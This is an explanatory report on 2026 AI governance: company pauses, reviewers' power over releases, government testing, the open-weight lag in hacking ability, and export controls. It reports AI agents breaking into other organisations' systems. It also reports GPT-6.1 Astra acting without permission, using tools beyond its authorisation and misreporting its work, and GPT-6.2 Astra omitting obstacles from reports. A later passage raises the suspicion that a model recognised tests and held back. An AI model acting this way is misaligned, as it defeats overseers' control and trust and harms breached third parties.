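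By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also still relies on Anthropic's example to influence other companies, which he says copy its safety practices to compete for staff. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to stay ahead pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

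### Does restraint come only after harm?

OpenAI's most drastic pauses followed incidents. The first came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, whereas the biologists of 1974 paused before anyone had fallen ill. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes of "a willingness to slow down" when its protections are insufficient, but before July it had not monitored all the training that needed it.

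Some of the evidence is more encouraging. The September incident harmed nobody, yet OpenAI stopped more work than it had in July. It also delayed parts of Astra's development because early tests suggested the model might reach the "Critical" level, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. That autumn it also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. OpenAI made these decisions before any damage occurred, but they all followed the Hugging Face incident, and the company would probably have been less cautious without it.

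American nuclear operators also changed their habits after an accident, and the change lasted because inspectors and a regulator kept checking long after the initial shock. By the end of 2026, AI companies had only begun to let outsiders check them. Their pauses had lasted days or weeks, too short for a rival to gain much. These pauses are good evidence that a company will stop to fix a fault it has just discovered, but almost no evidence that it would stay stopped for a year while a competitor overtook it.

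## Can reviewers stop the release of an AI model?

In June 2026 OpenAI delayed one release because the US government asked it to, and in September it cancelled another planned release after its own safety tests. No outside reviewer is known to have used a legal power to refuse a release in advance. Like the biology boards, most reviewers of AI models depend on those they review for access and can only advise. They differ in who appoints them, what they see and how early they see it.

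### Councils and boards inside companies

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. Google chose the members and gave them no power over its products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. A company that creates a reviewer voluntarily can also dissolve it, though this case offers little evidence of how well such a council could judge a product.

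OpenAI's board had far more formal power. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode showed that a board's legal authority counts for little when staff and investors side with the chief executive, although the dispute wasn't about holding back a particular model. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would mean it had no chance to stop the launch.

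OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee an independent board committee that can delay a release until a model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* ("OpenAI strengthens oversight with internal committee that can block AI releases"). The members are part-time directors who rely on OpenAI's staff for evidence, and the committee is not publicly known to have blocked any releases.

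Anthropic took a less direct approach with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can appoint a majority of its directors. Executives, not trustees, decide on releases, so the trust could stop one only by choosing directors willing to overrule the executives. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

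### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of an internal review stopping a planned release. OpenAI had aimed to launch it in October 2026 as an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

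In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and tried to use outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two unnamed safety evaluations. But it gave up less often when a task became hard, and Jain called the combination a trade-off. An agent that keeps going despite obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits that people set deliberately.

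Jain spoke for the company, but it isn't publicly known who made the final decision or whether the board's committee took part. Jain had become interim head of safety in July, when Johannes Heidecke left. At the same time, OpenAI placed its safety staff under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* ("New upheaval at the AI giant"). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company builds and launches models. The change also makes the reviewers answerable to someone who has to deliver research. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

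OpenAI lost less by cancelling the launch than it might have. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and that the company hoped to reuse the new version's base model in later ones. Releasing a model with known faults would also have been awkward that week. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

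The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1's cancellation. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening access to the model's less restricted versions.

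Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's full results to tell whether the successor had fixed the problem or OpenAI had decided to tolerate some of it. The cancellation also applied only to the public release. It left open whether a company should run a risky model internally, and the Hugging Face break-in in July began in an internal test.

### Government testers who need an invitation

The US government's main testing body can examine an AI model before and after launch, but it cannot forbid the launch. It is a small division of the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did the same on 5 May 2026. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

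Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear that the White House could mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. Either way, the centre can't block a launch, and without publishing its research it has few ways to put pressure on developers.

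On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the security agencies a role in reviewing models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

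An early draft of the order would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the 30-day period because laboratories could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A review that works as Sacks hoped would inform the government without delaying any release.

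The agencies finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and by then federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Without the text, outsiders cannot check which models the government has reviewed or what it asked developers to change.

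White House officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The June order contains no such exception. A voluntary scheme could hardly make a Chinese developer submit a model before release, but American agencies can download and test published weights without anyone's permission.

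GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has weak safeguards. When the non-profit SaferAI tested it, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### A release delayed by request

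The US government's clearest effect on a launch came before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was postponing the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it gave to the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as approving access customer by customer. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

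OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after officials approved it, according to Yeniçağ. The company had no known legal duty to wait. But the government had used export law against Anthropic in June, before OpenAI announced the delay, so OpenAI had reason to take a request seriously.

Britain's AISI has much less leverage. It tests unreleased models because developers let it, and it has no legal power to demand a model or forbid a launch. OpenAI asked both AISI and Irregular, a security company, to test GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills. AISI placed the model among the most capable, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Competent testers may therefore disagree about how far a model has advanced, which makes it harder for any of them to insist on a delay.

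### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before launch has missed most of its development. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are meant to solve this by examining training and internal use as well as the finished product. But evaluators who can check whether a company keeps its promises do not necessarily have the power to decide whether it may release a model.

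The White House Accord, signed the same month, contains a similar promise, but in early December the companies still had until the end of the year to hire their outside auditors, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) ("Who will keep watch over artificial intelligence?").

Companies face no set penalty for breaking these promises, but the promises may have legal effects later. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If a company released a model against its auditor's advice and the model caused harm, a victim's lawyers could use that advice against the company in court.

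### Laws that can compel

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for the most powerful models also cover open-weight ones, but a recall wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded.

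The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before launching a model, so the Commission would normally act once the model was on the market. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission is not known to have ordered any developer to withdraw a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this ban.

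As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve independent bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had some protection from lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Under both drafts, a private reviewer could withhold approval, but the developer could still release the model.

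| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it sees, and when | Can it refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board | Evidence from staff, before launch | It can delay one; no known use |
| OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI's management | Models in development | Their tests led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra |
| US testing centre | Commerce Department | Models that companies share, before and after launch | No |
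| Reviewers under the June order | US security agencies | Covered models, up to 30 days before release to partners | No |
| AISI | British government | Models that companies share, often before launch | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies, by agreement with outside bodies | Internal work, throughout development | Their promised role is to check compliance |
| European Commission | EU governments and parliament | Documents and models it demands, usually after launch | It can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market |

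### Can a reviewer refuse a company it depends on?

Most of the outside reviewers in the table need the developer's consent. The main objection to voluntary review is that a company can stop inviting a tester that causes trouble. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security says voluntary programmes work "only when they create real accountability". Her example is the reporting of software flaws, which improved once companies set up clear channels, timelines and legal protection for the people who report them.

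Two cases from 2026 are the best evidence that reviewers can stop or delay a release. OpenAI cancelled a launch because of tests by its own safety staff, and it delayed GPT-5.6 for a government that had no formal veto. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the June order was meant to work this way, with voluntary participation achieving much the same result as mandatory approval.

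But both cases depended on unusual circumstances. OpenAI could give up GPT-6.1 while it kept selling GPT-6, and the White House could punish defiance in ways that AISI could not. Neither case shows that a reviewer could stop a company from releasing a model it needed to catch up with a rival.

Informal pressure can also be unfair. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Five Democratic senators asked Trump in August to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent. They complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models,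 according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. A law with published standards would let a reviewer refuse a powerful company and would give that company grounds to challenge a bad refusal.

### Is mandatory review too slow?

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, has argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. Developers do replace their models quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day review that began at the older model's launch would have ended after the newer one was released. The biosecurity board's dispute over the bird flu papers lasted even longer, about half a year.

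A 30-day review would fit, though, especially if it ran alongside the developer's own tests, as Sacks expected. He also thought the framework should cover only models with a meaningful step up in hacking ability, which would exempt most minor updates. Cairncross's argument applies best to laws that specify technical tests in detail. A law could settle who must submit a model and who may reject it, and leave the tests to specialists who update them. The June order already directs the agencies to "maintain" their classified tests as well as develop them.

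Staffing is a harder problem than timing. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the government's testing centre has far less staff and computing power than the companies. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, suggested to Infosecurity Magazine that the laboratories should fund a joint public and private body backed by regulatory authority. Such a body might have enough testers, but its independence would depend on whether the laboratories could cut its funding after a decision they disliked.

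Even with more testers, a review might miss a danger if models behave differently when tested. OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggested little progress in biology, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the results. If Thezvi's guess is right, a longer review of the same kind would not help much. Reviewers would also need to see how the model had behaved during ordinary work inside the company. Embedded evaluators are the only outside reviewers whose planned role includes watching that work as it happens.

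## How long does restricted access keep a cyber capability scarce?

Restricted access keeps a hacking capability scarce only until another developer releases something similar without restrictions. In most measurements from 2026, that took four to seven months. Large companies with early access used the time to find and fix many more flaws, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could not keep up.

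### Who got access, and when

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The economist Mosk (2026) counts twelve launch partners in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed on 2 June, bringing the total from about 50 to about 200 in eight weeks.

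Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent bug bounty researchers did not get access either.

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such models publicly. In June it released Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at hacking tasks, and Fable 5, which was more widely available, though a government order took Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

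OpenAI restricted what its models would do as well as who could use them. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted security teams less restricted versions of its models, while accounts that OpenAI considers risky face tighter limits. When Astra reached ordinary customers in September, OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra.

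OpenAI followed on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, available to selected customers of its Daybreak Red tier. In its announcement, reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Almost free Chinese AI models rival the top American ones"), OpenAI listed Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the first users and promised wider access over time. Two large companies on that list, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, had also been launch partners in Glasswing.

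### What the newest models can do

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, built over five months with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators have a dedicated computer.

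Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted by its builders for the attacker to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* ("GPT-6.2 Astra passes the United Kingdom's hardest cyberattack test") reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target. The models started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login. They had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research section's Windows machines.

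GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

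A mistake in setting up the range's router let the models reach internal servers from the start, though still without a login, so the test is good evidence of what they can do inside a network but weak evidence that they could have got in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The network was small, used no cloud services, lacked the latest patches and had no security team to notice an intruder. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or some human guidance could have improved the models' results.

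Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. He also expects open-weight models to match Astra sometime in 2027, based on measurements of the lead time.

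### Measuring the lead time

AISI measures closed models' lead over open-weight ones by finding a closed model that scores about the same as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February, while V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran both on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range simulating a corporate network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

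AISI therefore put the lead at four to seven months. In 2025 its internal tests had shown six to ten.

Both ends of the new estimate are uncertain. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, which gives little basis for telling the strongest models apart. The seven-month figure comes mainly from one cyber range, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence. V4-Pro did even worse there than that figure implies, since it fell short of a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not among the best at hacking at the time. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lead.

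CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar answer with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But closed models had improved by then. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into a full attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 out of 100 and Mythos Preview scored 57.

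Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. NIST estimated the gap at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### Why the estimates differ

The difficulty of a test explains much of the disagreement. If most models can do most of the tasks, the best ones can't score much higher than the rest. The Israeli company A Security planted flaws in small web applications and set several models to find them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent, more than any of the closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Irregular used long, multi-stage attacks and got the opposite result. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's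 13 scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, shows the same pattern within a single experiment. WIRED reported the test in November, and Mediafax summarises the results. Vals built two simulated corporate networks and counted how many objectives each model achieved in them. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved about 81 per cent overall, and DeepSeek's open-weight model achieved 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company and using it to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Vals did not estimate how many months this difference represents, and two scenarios would be weak evidence for such an estimate.

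Measuring a lead in months also leaves out price. In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. AISI found a wider difference on its cyber range, where a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with the open-weight model for the price of one with the closed model. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, but they don't help if the model can never complete some step of the attack.

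Estimates of how long defenders have to prepare also depend on the starting date. AISI counts from a closed model's release, but Glasswing's launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the announcement. Defenders with early access may therefore have slightly longer than the published figures. Other defenders' preparation time starts when they get a comparable model, which may be the same day attackers get it.

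### Why the next gap may be different

All these estimates describe abilities that open-weight models had already reached. GLM-5.2 caught up with the models of February 2026, but AISI warned that this did not predict when an open-weight model would match the much larger advances of April.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight models had kept to their old pace, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, after those seven months plus their usual lag of four to seven months.

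According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, had produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts on one test, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. That result would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's index and Irregular's scenarios both showed it further behind, so it had probably caught up at turning flaws into attacks but not at running a long operation.

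The gap also depends on companies' decisions. Open-weight models exist only because their developers chose to publish the weights, and if a leading open-weight developer stopped publishing, the gap would grow at once. Restricting access to a closed model may also widen the gap, because rivals couldn't train their own models on its outputs.

### Z.ai waits two weeks

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was a small test of whether an open-weight developer will hold back a model. The company delayed it by two weeks for extra safety testing, then released it in August. That delay adds roughly a tenth to a lead of four to seven months.

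The delay was voluntary, and Z.ai had commercial reasons to hurry. It had listed in Hong Kong in January, and CAISI reports that its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. But the testing did not produce a model that refused to help attackers. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set it, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could bypass its safeguards. Its predecessor had the same weakness, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

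Even strong refusals would have given limited protection, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. An open-weight developer's most useful safety decision is whether to publish the model at all. Z.ai showed that it would wait two weeks, which is much easier than abandoning a finished model after a bad test result, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Did the companies with access use the time?

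The companies with early access found more flaws. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with Chinese technology firms that could not join, before and after the Glasswing firms received Mythos Preview. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, the main result was about 36 extra disclosed flaws per firm each month, a rise of about 120 per cent on a base of 29. The gain was smaller, about 40 per cent, when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China.

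Both comparisons have problems. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and a change in those rules could have distorted the larger figure, although Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Large Western firms are more like the Glasswing members, but some may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations with access, or had similar help from OpenAI, which would make the smaller figure too low. The smaller figure also covers less time, because Mosk ended that comparison in May, before Glasswing expanded.

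Attackers do not seem to have gained from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited about 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell partly because more flaws were disclosed. If defenders had been finding the flaws that attackers were about to use, the number would probably have fallen too.

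Mosk's study also can't separate the model's effect from that of the funding that came with it. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearer advantages were in writing exploits and in telling real flaws from false alarms, which saves defenders a lot of checking.

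### How fast would users have to install the fixes?

Suppose a fix is available on the first day of the lead time, and the number of unpatched systems halves every h months. After t months, the share still unpatched is (½)^(t/h).

| Unpatched systems halve every | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 6 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 40% | 25% | 20% |
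| 12 months | 79% | 71% | 67% |

How long a lead must last depends on h, the time it takes for the share of systems still exposed to halve. If h is one month, a six-month lead leaves about 2 per cent of systems exposed when the open-weight model arrives. If h is 12 months, the same lead leaves about 71 per cent exposed, and a seventh month of restriction lowers that only to about 67 per cent. Getting the exposed share below 5 per cent takes about 4.3 times h, so a four-month lead is long enough only if h is about four weeks or less, and a seven-month lead only if h is about seven weeks or less.

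Defenders lose part of the lead before there is a fix to install. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. The larger delay came before reporting, because people have to confirm each finding first. Five months into the project, only 9.8 per cent of the open-source findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed 202, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. If the unreported findings kept shrinking at that proportional rate, halving them would take almost three years. Some will be minor or false, and the checking may speed up, but this is far slower than any row of the table.

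Mosk found that software makers took no longer than before to fix reported flaws in their own products, even though more were reported. In a single version of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as were found with an earlier model two versions before.

Assuming steady halving also understates how long the slowest cases take. Mosk cites research on zero-days showing that, after someone detects an attack, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days but a mean of 34. Under steady halving, the mean would be only about 1.4 times the median. The observed mean is nearly four times the median because a minority of flaws stay open for very long periods, and attackers can look for those. These figures cover only the time software makers take to produce a patch. Users add a further delay when they put off installing it, as WannaCry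 showed.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, since comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, so even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a while. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days.

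### Defenders without access

When access is restricted to give defenders a head start, only the defenders with access get one. Cogent, a security company, points out that Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and left out thousands of software companies and open-source projects. Mosk concludes that the programme made software from some countries more secure than software from others.

Some benefits spread beyond the firms with access to Mythos. Customers of Microsoft or Apple are safer if those companies repair their products, even if the customers have never used the model. Independent researchers also shifted their attention to some firms that never got it. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

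Open-weight models offer smaller defenders another option. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a security company, used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. His point is strongest for organisations that install fixes slowly, because a better tool for finding flaws helps them little.

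Anthropic could admit more of these defenders, but each new member is another possible source of misuse. If each member had a one in a thousand chance each month of letting an unauthorised person use its access, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 1 per cent a month with 12 members and 18 per cent with 200, though Anthropic could close a leaked account. Anthropic has also offered outsiders weaker help, including a security tool that runs on a publicly available model. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned and could change themselves.

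Volunteer maintainers may need time more than access to a stronger model. Several told Anthropic that they were already badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could write the fixes.

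## Can governments classify AI cyber capabilities, and do they want restraint themselves?

Governments can keep parts of an AI hacking capability secret, including a model's weights and the flaws it has found, but they can't easily hide that the capability exists or stop foreign developers from matching it. Neither the United States nor China is known to have accepted any limit on using such models for its own spying. The US government came closest to treating commercial models as state secrets in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two of them under an order that lasted 18 days.

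### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described this as the first export control to target specific AI models.

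The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Checking its own customers would still have missed many users, because other companies build Anthropic's models into sales platforms and coding tools. National Law Review warned those companies that a foreign employee could break the rules just by using an internal tool that passed requests to Fable 5.

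The letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that other public models could do the same things.

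Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for moving so fast. If officials thought foreigners could reach a dangerous capability, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. But officials published neither the letter nor their evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger justified switching off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

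The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

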